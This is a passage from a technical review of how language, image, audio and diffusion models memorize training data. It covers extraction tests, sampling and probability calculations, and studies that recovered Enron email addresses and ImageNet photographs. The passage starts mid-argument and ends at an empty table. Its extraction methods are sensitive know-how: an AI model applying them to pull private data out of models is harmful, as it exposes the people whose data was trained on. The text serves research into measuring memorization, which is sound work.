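Even within text, models can memorize passages at different rates when the number of copies is the same. Carlini and colleagues also tested T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model that learns by filling in deleted words. It memorized 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, about a fifteenth of GPT-Neo's rate for the same number of copies. The training method may not be the only cause of the difference, because the two models also trained on different data and had to complete different parts of the passages.

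Repetition is therefore a good explanation for why a model memorizes one passage or picture and not another, but by itself it does not adequately explain why text models seem to copy more than image models.

### What equal repetition would mean

A fair comparison would have to count how often a model sees an example during training, not just how many copies are in the data:

exposures = copies × passes through the training data

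Somepalli and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with 16 images per step, or 1.6 million images counting repeats. With a set of 10,000 images, each one appeared about 160 times in training even if the set had no duplicates. In the mosaic memory experiment, each book was used once, so a passage with one copy appeared only once.

Two datasets with the same share of duplicates can have quite different effects on a model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, but the number of repeats per document varied. The models predicted new text worst at an intermediate number of repeats. The experiment measured the quality of the models, not memorization.

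*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) shows that the same number of exposures can have different effects. In its tests with canaries in synthetic emails, canaries that appeared twice left a clear signal when the data also contained others that appeared up to 64 times, but the signal seemed to vanish when every canary appeared twice. Canaries also left a stronger signal when they appeared later in training.

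In music, the amount of repetition also depends on whether we count recordings or compositions. If a training set contains the same recording of a song on three albums, along with 50 cover versions, it has three copies of the recording but 53 instances of the composition. A test for copied recordings should use three as the count, while a test for copied melodies should use 53.

### The missing evidence for audio

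Researchers have found repeated audio in training data but haven't shown how the number of repeats affects copying by music or sound generators. They did vary how often the canaries were repeated in speech-recognition experiments, but those models produce text.

Bralios and colleagues used a program to search TANGO's training data for duplicates. It flagged 276 groups, but listening confirmed only 88, so an automatic count would have been about three times too high. TANGO reproduced none of these small groups, but images with so few copies were rarely reproduced in the CIFAR-10 experiment either, so this doesn't show that repetition has no effect on audio models.

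Stable Audio 2's developers looked only for exact replicas, so the 5,566 repeated recordings they found may not include remasters or covers. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a version of that method that also reduces the influence of repeated captions. The researchers tested it on 60 recordings that resembled many others in the training data, because they expected the model to reproduce those most easily. They didn't vary the number of copies, so the results can't confirm that expectation.

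The six songs in *GEMA v Suno* are hits that probably exist online in many reissues, live recordings and covers. Repetition could explain why Suno's model memorized them, but checking this would require counting the versions in its training data.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) shows how researchers could test the effect of repetition in text. The researchers divided excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, into 12 about equally predictable groups of 2,810. Each excerpt appeared in training between one and 128 times. The researchers then trained models with about 3 billion parameters on these excerpts and a much larger collection of web text.

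In a similar music experiment, researchers could use newly composed pieces and repeat some as the same recording, some as remastered versions and some as new performances. They could then count copied recordings and copied compositions separately, with comparable unseen pieces as a baseline.

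## Sequence length, supplied context and sampling

A model may reproduce a passage in one extraction test but not in another, however often the passage appeared in the training data. The result depends on how much of the original the tester supplies, how much the model must reproduce, how the program picks each token, and how many attempts the model gets. Text researchers choose these settings differently from image and music researchers, so their results could differ even if the models had memorized equal amounts.

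### The probability of an exact copy

The probability that an autoregressive model reproduces a suffix exactly is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. What the model would generate after a mistake doesn't affect this probability, because one wrong token rules out an exact copy.

If each of those probabilities is 0.99, the model reproduces 50 tokens with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. For 400 tokens, about 200 words, the probability is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 0.018.

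The book studies counted a 50-token suffix as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* points out that this requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. At most three of the 50 tokens can have a probability as low as 0.1, and then all the others must have a probability of 1. For a 400-token suffix, the same threshold requires an average of about 0.98.

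### Why the probability per token changes

The 400-token figure assumes that every token is equally likely to be correct. That assumption fails when a memorized passage is hard to start but easy to continue. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting the first token of a poem right and a 99.9% chance for each token after that. It will reproduce 50 tokens with a probability of 9.5% and 400 tokens with a probability of 6.7%. Assuming a constant probability based only on the 50-token result would give about 95.4% per token and predict only seven 400-token copies in a billion attempts.

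Some real passages behave like this poem. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with excerpts from public-domain books, some of which they repeated up to 128 times. They gave their 8-billion-parameter model the first 50 tokens of each of the 500 most repeated excerpts. For 248 of them, it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without a mistake. If the model had a constant 99% chance of getting each token right, the chance of doing this for a given excerpt would be about 10⁻³⁵. An error rate measured on short passages can therefore be useless for predicting errors in long ones. The result doesn't give the actual token probabilities, because the researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token.

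Other studies suggest that starting a memorized passage is harder than continuing it. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model's uncertainty about the next token drops around the point where a memorized continuation begins. Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found that later tokens in a passage were up to ten times easier to extract than earlier ones. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, found that the parts of a network that start a memorized passage could also continue it, but those that only continue it could not start it.

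In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the probability of getting the next token right was closer to constant. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 9,723 medical questions with answers, then counted how many words of each example the model continued correctly before its first mistake. The counts roughly followed a geometric distribution, as they would if the probability were constant, and getting one token right depended only weakly on getting the earlier ones right. However, the longest match was just 16 words after 100 passes through the data, so there were no long memorized passages to measure. A constant probability may therefore be a good description only of weak memorization.

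The difference matters for music because its token sequences are long. Ten seconds of MusicGen's audio takes 2,000 tokens. If a model gave each correct token a 99% probability, it would reproduce all 2,000 about twice in a billion attempts. If that probability rose to almost 100% after the first second, an exact copy could be common. The published music audits report matches but not token probabilities, so they can't show which pattern music models follow.

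### Three lengths that studies mix up

"Length" can refer to the training example, the prefix or the suffix, and each affects the result differently. Speicher and colleagues varied the length of the training example and found that longer random strings were harder to memorize. Carlini and colleagues found that longer sequences were easier to extract, but they varied only the length of the prefix. The suffix was always 50 tokens, so a 500-token sequence had a 450-token prefix. Their finding is therefore about how much text the tester supplies.

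#### The prefix

Carlini and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model on passages from a set rich in repeated text. It completed 33% of them when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. On a random sample of the training data, it completed only 7%, even with 950 tokens of context.

A longer prefix helps partly because it narrows down which document the model should continue. For passages with 100 copies in the training data, 15.8% of the model's outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% matched a continuation of the same prefix somewhere in the training data. About half of the matching outputs would therefore have counted as failures in the usual test, which accepts only the expected suffix.

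Tiwari and Suh found that longer prefixes worked better on average, but 33% to 42% of individual sequences were easier to extract with a shorter one. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports that longer prefixes reveal less additional memorization for four-token names than for 50-token suffixes. A model can produce a name such as "United States of America" without a specific prompt.

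Where a prefix starts can affect copying more than its length does. The models in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* were trained on text in windows of 8,192 tokens. A short prefix from the beginning of a window produced the most copying, and in the smaller models, lengthening it reduced copying. When the prefix started only 64 or 128 tokens into the window, copying fell sharply. A longer prefix then increased copying, but it stayed below the level reached from the start of the window.

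Every repeat of an excerpt in that experiment started at the beginning of a window. On the web, copies of a passage appear at different places in documents, so a model trained on them probably depends less on position. Even so, a test that uses only the openings of training documents may find more memorization than one that starts at random places. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* reports the same difference for book excerpts.

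#### The suffix

A 50-token suffix is longer than a typical sentence, so a model will rarely complete it by chance, but it is still short enough to test on thousands of passages. In the Wikipedia test, 10-token suffixes produced many false positives. The 50-token prefix is mostly a convention. Xu and colleagues list earlier studies with prefixes from 20 to 1,998 tokens.

Changing the suffix length can change which model seems to memorize more. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* compares two models with the same design and data. One was trained on ordinary text, and the other was also trained to fill in a missing stretch from the text on both sides. With 32-token suffixes, 3,279 of about 337,000 passages were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 from the fill-in model. But the fill-in model was ahead on passages repeated 128 times. The longer the suffix, the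 more repetitions it took for the fill-in model to overtake the ordinary one, because the ordinary model more often assigned near-certain probability to a long continuation.

### Does the surrounding text matter?

People rarely give a deployed model only a prefix. A chatbot may also receive instructions or documents from a search. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, 2026) tested how such added context affects extraction, using about 50,000 random passages of web text and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured the probability of each 32-token suffix after its prefix alone, and then with a document before the prefix. The document was either the most or the least relevant one in a collection of 67,655. They counted a suffix as extractable if its probability was above about one in nine million.

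The table gives the number of extractable suffixes with the prefix alone and then with the most relevant document added:

| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 116 → 95 | 384 → 387 | 659 → 672 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87 → 74 | 325 → 317 | 582 → 592 |
| Falcon 7B | 44 → 44 | 285 → 279 | 571 → 567 |

Quadrupling the prefix length had a far larger effect than adding a document. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that added context suppresses extraction more often than it enables it, but these totals clearly fall only for the shortest prefix, and only in two of the models.

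The totals also don't show that added context made some suffixes more likely and others less likely. With a 32-token prefix from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama 3 assigned the next lines a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adding a document that began with a question about the word for a lover of silence made them about 250,000 times more likely. In another case, an added document reduced the probability of business-directory boilerplate from 5.7% to almost zero. Such changes occurred mostly in suffixes near the threshold, while strongly memorized ones usually remained extractable.

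Some of these suffixes may be predictable rather than memorized. One example in the study is a series of website error messages that differ in little but the line number. Predictable suffixes affect the counts more than the comparison, because each passage is its own control.

Chat formatting had a much larger effect than the added documents. It places a marker that starts the assistant's reply between the prefix and the suffix, so the two no longer form one continuous passage. The change greatly reduced measured memorization in all three models. A low extraction rate from a chatbot may therefore partly reflect its prompt format.

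### A prefix is part of the work, but a caption is not

In the usual text test, the tester gives the model half of a 100-token passage and asks for the other half. In an image test that uses a caption, the model gets a description of the picture and has to produce every pixel itself.

The text test therefore measures what someone could extract if they already had part of the work, and the caption test what they could extract from a description. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker probably won't be able to extract a string if the model needs an exact 100-token prompt to produce it. An image caption may be easier to guess. For example, Stable Diffusion copied shop photographs when prompted with short product descriptions.

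Testing image models with captions is comparable to giving a text model only a title, an author and a short description, while the usual text test is comparable to giving an image model part of the picture. Music models have been tested both ways. MusicLM's developers gave the model up to ten seconds of the original recording, and GEMA gave Suno the lyrics and a description of the style.

### Greedy decoding, sampling and repeated attempts

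Greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a memorized passage because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. The model's most likely token was correct for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct 37th token ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore selected a wrong token and never returned to the original text. With the correct 37th token, it would have reproduced the whole suffix, because every remaining correct token ranked first.

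Top-k sampling can select that second choice. It also scales up the probabilities of the k tokens it keeps so that they add up to 100%. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 50% and 30%, for example, top-2 sampling raises them to 62.5% and 37.5%. With k set to 40, Pythia had a 16.2% chance of producing the complete suffix in a single attempt.

If p is the probability of success in one attempt, the probability of failing n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

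1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 16.2% per attempt, the model has a 65% chance of producing the suffix within six attempts and a 95% chance within 17. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 attempts to reach a 95% chance.

A tester with access to the model's probabilities doesn't need to make these attempts. They can run the model once over the prefix and the real suffix, multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens to get p, and put p into the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that fill in masked text, multiplying the probability of each token at the step where the model fills it in.

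#### The Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues used this method on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that are in the Pythia models' training data. With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the 50-token suffixes. With top-k sampling and unlimited attempts, it would reproduce at most 9.04%. The rate cannot go higher because top-k sampling never produces a suffix that contains a token outside the 40 most likely.

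The 9.04% is an upper limit, and many of those suffixes would take an impractical number of attempts to produce. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4% of the suffixes had at least a 90% chance of appearing. For unseen emails, the figure was 0.3%, so the predictability of the text explains little of the result. But the unseen emails came from a collection made for testing spam filters, and they may be more or less predictable than office correspondence.

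Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk from a user who tries only a few times. About 1.3% of the suffixes had a 50% chance of appearing only after more than 17 attempts. Tiwari and Suh used a somewhat different criterion and found that random sampling needed between 3 and 81 attempts, usually no more than about 20, to extract more than greedy decoding.

The choice of method can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate on the Enron emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate with repeated sampling at every number of attempts. If the ranking can reverse for two similar text models trained on the same data, a greedy text test is a poor basis for comparison with an image test that uses random sampling.

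#### Repeated attempts with images

The formula works for image models too, but the tester has to estimate p from the share of generated pictures that are copies. The result also depends on how many copies count as a success. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* generated 500 pictures per caption and investigated a caption only if at least ten were nearly identical to each other. Suppose a model copies a training image in 1% of its attempts. Among 500 pictures, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one copy but only about a 3% chance of producing ten. The image test would therefore usually miss copying that a text test with 500 attempts would count as a success.

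### Adding up the near-copies

The product formula gives the probability of one exact suffix. The probability of any near-copy is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs within the chosen edit distance. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion outputs differ from a 50-token suffix by at most two substitutions. Random sampling avoids listing them, but a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

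*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes a cheaper method:

1. The program starts with the prefix and extends it with each of the 40 likeliest next tokens.
2. It keeps the 20 likeliest partial outputs and extends each of those in 40 ways, which gives 800 candidates.
3. It again keeps the best 20, and repeats this for each token until the last.
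4. At the last token, it keeps all 800 candidates, picks out those within five token edits of the original, and adds their probabilities.

The sum can't exceed the true probability, because the program calculates each candidate's probability exactly and can only err by missing near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. It works well for memorized text because a likely copy has to follow the model's top choices at nearly every step. A copy that reaches the 0.1% threshold over 50 tokens can depart from the top choice at most nine times.

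For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix and at least a 71.6% chance of producing a near-copy. An exact-match test counts only exact copies, so it misses most of the outputs that a reader would consider essentially the same text.

The method can miss less likely copies. Cooper and colleagues used it on *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, it raised the extractable share of the novel from 12.3% to 18.7%. At the far lower probabilities they used to identify memorization, it found 51.5%, less than the 68.5% for exact copies. Near-verbatim copies include exact ones, so the method must have missed many unlikely copies.

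Tiwari and Suh's results seem to contradict the finding that near-copies add much. In their tests of four-token names with top-k sampling, 85% to 95% of the names were no easier to extract with one or two wrong tokens. But they compared the exact name with versions containing a specified number of errors, whereas the beam-search method adds the exact copy and the near-copies together. A wrong token also matters more in a short name, where it can lead the model to a different name, than in a long passage where the only difference is a space beside a dash.

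### Settings for a fair comparison

A fair comparison between media would give every model the same kind of help, either only a description of the work or the same share of the original, such as the first tenth of a story, picture or song. The excerpts should also start at comparable points, since openings may be easier to continue than passages from the middle.

Output length is harder to match across media. Using 50 tokens for every medium would compare 25 words with a quarter of a second of music. A tester could instead choose a length for each medium at which works outside the training data pass the copying test equally rarely, such as once in a thousand outputs. Output length can change which model appears to memorize more, so the tester should also report results for shorter and longer outputs.

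Diffusion models have no close equivalent of greedy decoding, so the main comparison should use random sampling, with the same number of attempts and the same rule for success. Temperature, which controls how random a language model's choices are, and guidance, which controls how strongly a caption steers an image, should stay at their usual settings. The unseen works should also get the same number of attempts, because more attempts make a false match more likely. If each output has a 0.1% chance of a false match, 100 independent outputs have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one.

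With 100 attempts, such a test would have a 95% chance of finding a copy only if the model produced it at least 3% of the time. It would miss many of the less likely copies that researchers can find by calculating token probabilities, but its detection limit would be the same for every medium.

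## Autoregressive and diffusion models compared within one medium

Some researchers have compared autoregressive and diffusion models within one medium, which helps separate the effect of the method from that of the medium. The autoregressive models generally copied more of their training data, but the size of the gap depends on the input the tester gives the model, and few of the comparisons used models of the same size trained on the same data.

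### Extracting images from token-predicting models

In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted training images from three families of image generators. All were trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.27 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and generate a picture from a class label.

- VAR predicts the tokens for a very coarse version of the picture, then for finer and finer versions.
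- RAR predicts 256 tokens one at a time.
- MAR generates batches of tokens, but its tokens are continuous values, and a small diffusion model inside it produces them.

The extraction had three steps:

1. The researchers gave VAR and RAR all the tokens of a training image at once and measured how many the model predicted correctly. For MAR, they revealed 5% of the tokens and measured how close its predictions were for the rest. This is much faster than generating a picture, so they could check the whole training set. They kept the five best-predicted images in each class, or 5,000 per model.
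2. They gave the model the first tokens of each candidate and had it generate the rest. The prefix was 30 tokens for VAR and RAR and five for MAR. With longer prefixes, the models began to reproduce ImageNet pictures they had never seen.
3. They turned the tokens back into a picture and counted a copy if its SSCD similarity to the original was at least 0.75.

VAR-d30, the largest VAR model, reproduced 698 of its 5,000 candidates. RAR-XXL reproduced 36, and MAR-H reproduced 5. The researchers extracted nothing from smaller versions of these models. VAR-d30 reproduced at least one photograph from the class label alone, without any prefix.

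None of the copies matched the original token for token, so the exact-match test used for text would have found no memorization at all.

Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, repeated the extraction and got 672 images from VAR-d30 and 75 from RAR-XXL. They think their results differ from the original ones because the original experiment ran across several machines and left out some images. VAR-d30 copied about nine times as many images as RAR-XXL, even though both are autoregressive, possibly because VAR's first 30 tokens give a rough version of the whole picture, while RAR's first 30 are only 12% of its tokens.

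The two models also seem to store images in different layers. Kasliwal and colleagues looked for neurons that respond much more strongly to one training image than to others. In VAR, these neurons were mostly in early layers while the model generated the coarse picture and in deeper layers when it added detail. In RAR, they were mostly in the middle and later layers. Halving the weights of the most selective 10% of neurons in VAR-d30 cut the number of extracted images from 672 to 110, with some loss of picture quality.

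### Do diffusion models copy fewer images?

Kowalczuk and colleagues compare their 698 images with the results of *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which generated 175 million Stable Diffusion pictures. They put its total at 50 copies, although the study found 107. The comparison doesn't isolate the method of generation, because VAR-d30 has 2.1 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Stable Diffusion, and it received part of each image, while Stable Diffusion received only a caption. The VAR search was also more efficient because it used the model's own predictions to choose candidates.

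A fairer test would give a diffusion model the same part of the same photograph and have it fill in the rest. According to Wang and Asokan, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* also reports that diffusion models filled in hidden parts of training images more faithfully than hidden parts of unseen ones. But nobody has counted copies this way for ImageNet diffusion models similar in size to VAR and RAR.

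Kowalczuk and colleagues compared autoregressive and diffusion image models with membership inference, using the strongest test available for each. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they identified 94.6% of the training images of VAR-d30 and 49.8% of those of RAR-XXL, both autoregressive models. The highest rate among eight diffusion models trained on ImageNet was 6.4%.

Model size explains part of this gap. Among the autoregressive models, the detection rate rose steeply with size. The smallest VAR model has 310 million parameters, fewer than any of the diffusion models. The test identified 3.1% of its training images, compared with 6.4% for SiT-XL/2, a diffusion model with 675 million parameters.

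Training length probably doesn't explain the gap, since the diffusion models trained for about twice as long on average. Longer training should have made their images easier to detect.

The tests might also favor autoregressive models. To check this, the researchers ran one simple test on every model, based only on its training error for each image. The test identified 1.4% to 5.7% of the training images for the autoregressive models and about 1% for the diffusion models, no better than chance. This supports a real difference between the two types of model. However, a diffusion model's error depends on how much noise the tester adds, and this test used one random noise level per image, which could hide a weak signal.

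The researchers offer three explanations. First, an autoregressive model gives a probability for every token, which a tester can use directly. Second, each of those probabilities provides partly separate evidence. Third, an autoregressive model learns from many predictions about an image in each training step, while a diffusion model learns from a single noised version. The first two make memorization easier to detect, and only the third would make a model memorize more.

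MAR is consistent with the idea that diffusion reduces copying, because it uses a diffusion component instead of token probabilities and had the fewest extracted images. But it also received a much shorter prefix than the other two models.

### Diffusion models for text

Text allows a better-controlled comparison. A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills in one or more of them at each step, using the visible text on both sides.

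*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* compares two models of 1.1 billion parameters, one autoregressive and one diffusion. Both trained first on the same web text, with the same tokenizer and amount of computation, and then on Enron emails. The researchers gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address and calculated its chance of producing the address exactly. They counted an address as extractable if the model had at least a 50% chance of producing it within 10,000 attempts.

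Of 3,000 addresses, 213 were extractable from the autoregressive model and 16 from the diffusion model. For phone numbers, the counts were five and zero.

Some of these addresses may have been guessable from a name earlier in the email, which would help whichever model predicts text better. The researchers matched the two models on computation rather than prediction quality, so the diffusion model may have learned the emails less well overall. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the image comparison because both models had the same data, size and prompts.

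#### Filling in fewer tokens at a time

The 16 addresses came from the slowest setting, in which the diffusion model filled in one token per step. When it filled in the whole address at once, none was extractable.

For example, suppose two tokens are missing, and the model gives "Anna Lee" and "John Ray" a 50% chance each. If it fills both positions in the same step, it samples each token independently, so "Anna Lee" and "Anna Ray" each have a 25% chance. If it fills one position first, that token determines the other, and "Anna Lee" has a 50% chance.

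The paper proves that more steps never lower the probability of an exact copy, provided that tokens are filled in in the same order and that seeing more of the correct text never makes the remaining tokens harder to predict. Experiments on the 1.1-billion-parameter model were consistent with this. In LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion language model, the number of extractable addresses rose from nine with one step to 179 with one token per step.

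Using fewer steps to speed up a diffusion model may therefore also reduce copying. But the number of steps doesn't explain the difference between the two smaller models, since the diffusion model was already filling in one token at a time. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from training, because an autoregressive model is always trained to continue a passage from its beginning, while a diffusion model is trained to fill in missing tokens at random positions.

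#### Which tokens the model sees

If so, a prefix test suits the autoregressive model better. Wang and Asokan tested this by changing which part of a passage the model sees. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, another diffusion language model, on 10,000 texts from the Pile. They then showed each model 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checked whether it filled in the other 50 exactly.

| Tokens shown | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
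|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Last 50 | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 0.14% |
| Middle 50 | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| 50 at random positions | 0.37% | 0.11% |

Showing LLaDA both ends of a passage more than doubled its rate compared with showing it a prefix of the same total length. Predictability may explain some of the increase, because text on both sides makes a gap easier to fill even in a passage the model has never seen.

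When the missing tokens were at random positions, LLaDA recovered 56% of them but reproduced only 0.37% of the passages in full. Many of the gaps were probably short and easy to guess from the surrounding tokens, so the share of correct tokens is a poor measure of verbatim copying.

Diffusion models can also reproduce earlier text from the text that follows it. After Wang and Asokan trained LLaDA on pairs of questions and answers, it reproduced 10.3% of the answers from the questions and 3.4% of the questions from the answers. A test that only has a model continue a text would miss the copied questions.

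LLaDA recovered fewer email addresses when the researchers made it fill in short blocks from left to right than when it could fill in any position, so imitating an autoregressive model's order didn't make it copy like one.

#### The gap when both models use the surrounding text

Wang and Asokan also compared LLaDA with Llama 2 7B, an autoregressive model of similar size, after fine-tuning both on 10,000 Enron emails. Given only the text before each address, Llama recovered 35.9% of the addresses and LLaDA 16.3%. When LLaDA could also see the text after the address, it recovered 40.5%. Before fine-tuning, it had recovered 1.4% in the same test, so most of these addresses were not easy to guess from context alone.

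An autoregressive model can use the later text indirectly. The researchers had Llama generate 16 candidates for each address, added the rest of the email to each candidate, and kept the one that made the complete text most likely. This raised its rate to about 50%.

Llama was still ahead, but by much less than in the prefix test. The masks also revealed how many tokens each address contained, which helped LLaDA. Wang and Asokan say a strictly fair comparison isn't possible because the models differ in design and original training. Their results show that the choice of test can account for much of the measured gap, but can't show how much the training method contributes.

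### An experiment with abstract puzzles

All of these extraction tests give the model part of the original. In *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models* (2024), Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky avoided this by having both kinds of model generate new examples without being given any part of an original.

The researchers used puzzles similar to those in some intelligence tests. Each puzzle has three rows of three panels, and one rule applies to every row, such as adding one object in each new panel. They encoded each object's shape, size and color as whole numbers, so they could look for exact copies without an image similarity score. Both kinds of model trained on the same 4,000 puzzles for each rule.

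During training, the diffusion model DiT-S generated 800,000 puzzles. None was an exact copy of a training puzzle or contained a copied row. After training, 4.1% of the puzzles generated by the autoregressive model GPT2-M were exact copies, and 14.9% of its rows were copied.

DiT-S did reproduce individual panels, and more often than GPT2-M (34.0% against 26.8%). But its panels matched a control set of unseen puzzles about as often as they matched the training set, so the matching panels were probably common ones. GPT2-M also matched the two sets about equally often at first. After about 250,000 training steps, it began to match the training set more often, which is evidence of memorization.

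GPT2-M had twice as many layers as DiT-S, each twice as wide. Wang and colleagues found similar results in their other diffusion models, some larger than DiT-S, so size may not explain all of the difference. The diffusion models also treated the whole numbers as continuous values and rounded the results, which an autoregressive model doesn't need to do.

The experiment also shows that autoregressive models may do better on prefix-based extraction tests partly because they are better at completing a prefix, whether or not they have memorized what follows. When the models had to complete an unseen puzzle from its first eight panels, GPT2-M followed the rule 62.4% of the time and DiT-S 45.2%. When they generated puzzles from scratch, the diffusion models followed the rules more consistently.

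### Why diffusion models start copying late

In theory, a diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly would produce nothing but copies. During training, it has to recover the original from a noised picture. The best possible guess is a weighted average of the training pictures, in which closer pictures get more weight:

weight of a picture ∝ exp(−distance² / (2 × noise²))

Suppose the training set has two pictures, at distances of 1 and 2 from the noised picture. At a noise level of 2, the closer one gets 59% of the weight, so the best guess is a blend. At a noise level of 0.5, the closer one gets 99.8%. As the noise falls during generation, a perfect model would converge on a single training picture.

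Real models usually stop training long before they learn to do this. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces. The quality of the generated faces stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs were in the set. Copying began later, after a number of steps proportional to the size of the set:

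steps before copying begins ≈ 300 × number of training pictures

With 1,000 photographs, copying would begin after about 300,000 steps, leaving 200,000 steps in which the model produces good new faces. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would begin before the faces reached their best quality. The factor of 300 steps per photograph applies only to this model and setup. Wider networks reached both their best quality and the start of copying sooner.

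*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) found the same proportional relation for CIFAR-10 images, using a model with about 500 million parameters. When trained on 16,384 images and stopped just before copying began, the model produced its best images, and none were copies.

They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate images from the same starting noise. Early in training, the models generated nearly identical faces, so they must have learned general features of faces rather than particular photographs. Once copying began, their outputs diverged, and each model's faces grew more like those in its own training set.

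The relation also held for text. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion language model on between 64 and 1,024 short Wikipedia passages. The model first got better at predicting unseen text, then began to copy its training passages after a time proportional to their number.

#### Why a larger training set delays copying

Both groups of researchers found that copying began later with larger training sets even when they used the whole set in every step, so that the model saw each picture equally often regardless of the set's size. The delay is therefore not because a model sees each picture less often when the set is larger.

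They attribute this to training, which reduces the average error over all the pictures. A feature that many faces share affects much of that average, so the model learns it quickly. The details of one photograph in a set of 10,000 affect only a ten-thousandth of the average, so the model learns them much more slowly.

By the same reasoning, a picture with 100 copies has 100 times as much influence and should be copied much sooner than the rest. This would explain why Stable Diffusion mostly copies heavily duplicated pictures. The same reasoning also means that counting exposures isn't enough to predict copying, because if the number of steps before copying stays the same when each step includes ten times as many pictures, the model will have seen each picture ten times as often by then.

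The theory also fits the ImageNet membership tests reasonably well. Among the diffusion models, the two trained for the most steps (6.5 million and 7 million) had the highest detection rates (4.9% and 6.4%).

*Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the change in another way, using a kind of text diffusion that replaces tokens with random ones instead of masking them. The model can restore each training passage from a range of damaged versions. As the training set grows, this range shrinks for training passages and expands for unseen ones, until the two are indistinguishable. Repairing a damaged passage therefore does not by itself show that the model memorized it.

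This theory explains why diffusion models can avoid copying, but not why they would copy less than autoregressive models. GPT2-M also matched training and unseen puzzles equally often before it began to memorize. To explain the difference, researchers would need to train both kinds of model on the same data and compare when copying begins.

### How guidance can strengthen copying

Text-to-image models usually use classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the model makes one prediction of the finished picture with the prompt and one without it. The program then exaggerates the difference:

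guided prediction = prediction without prompt + g × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The guidance scale g is often 7.5 in Stable Diffusion. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* reports that when the prompt belongs to a memorized image, the model already predicts something close to that image at the first step, when its input is only noise. Without the prompt, it predicts something close to the average of all training images.

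Suppose one value in the model's compressed version of the picture averages 0.5 over the training set and is 0.6 in the memorized image. The guided prediction is then

0.5 + 7.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1.25

This overshoots the memorized value, so the first step pushes the picture strongly in that direction. At the next step, both predictions start from the altered picture, so even the prediction without the prompt shifts toward the memorized image. If both predictions reach 0.6 by the end, there is no difference left to exaggerate, and the result is 0.6.

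Tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4 support this account. Of the 446 captions tried, 135 produced at least one copy. The model's first prediction with the prompt was closer to the training image for these 135 captions than for the others.

In *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) describe the early steps as a basin that draws the picture toward a memorized image. They reduced copying by turning guidance on only after the picture had left the basin. They also proposed guiding the picture in the opposite direction at the start so that it leaves sooner.

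Guidance can amplify a memorized image, but the image must already be in the weights. Copying can also happen without guidance, as it did in the CIFAR-10 model that had no captions. The autoregressive models VAR and RAR can use guidance too, but Kowalczuk and colleagues left it off, so it didn't contribute to the 698 copies.

### Which comparisons are controlled

The table shows one main extraction result for each combination of medium and method.

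| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
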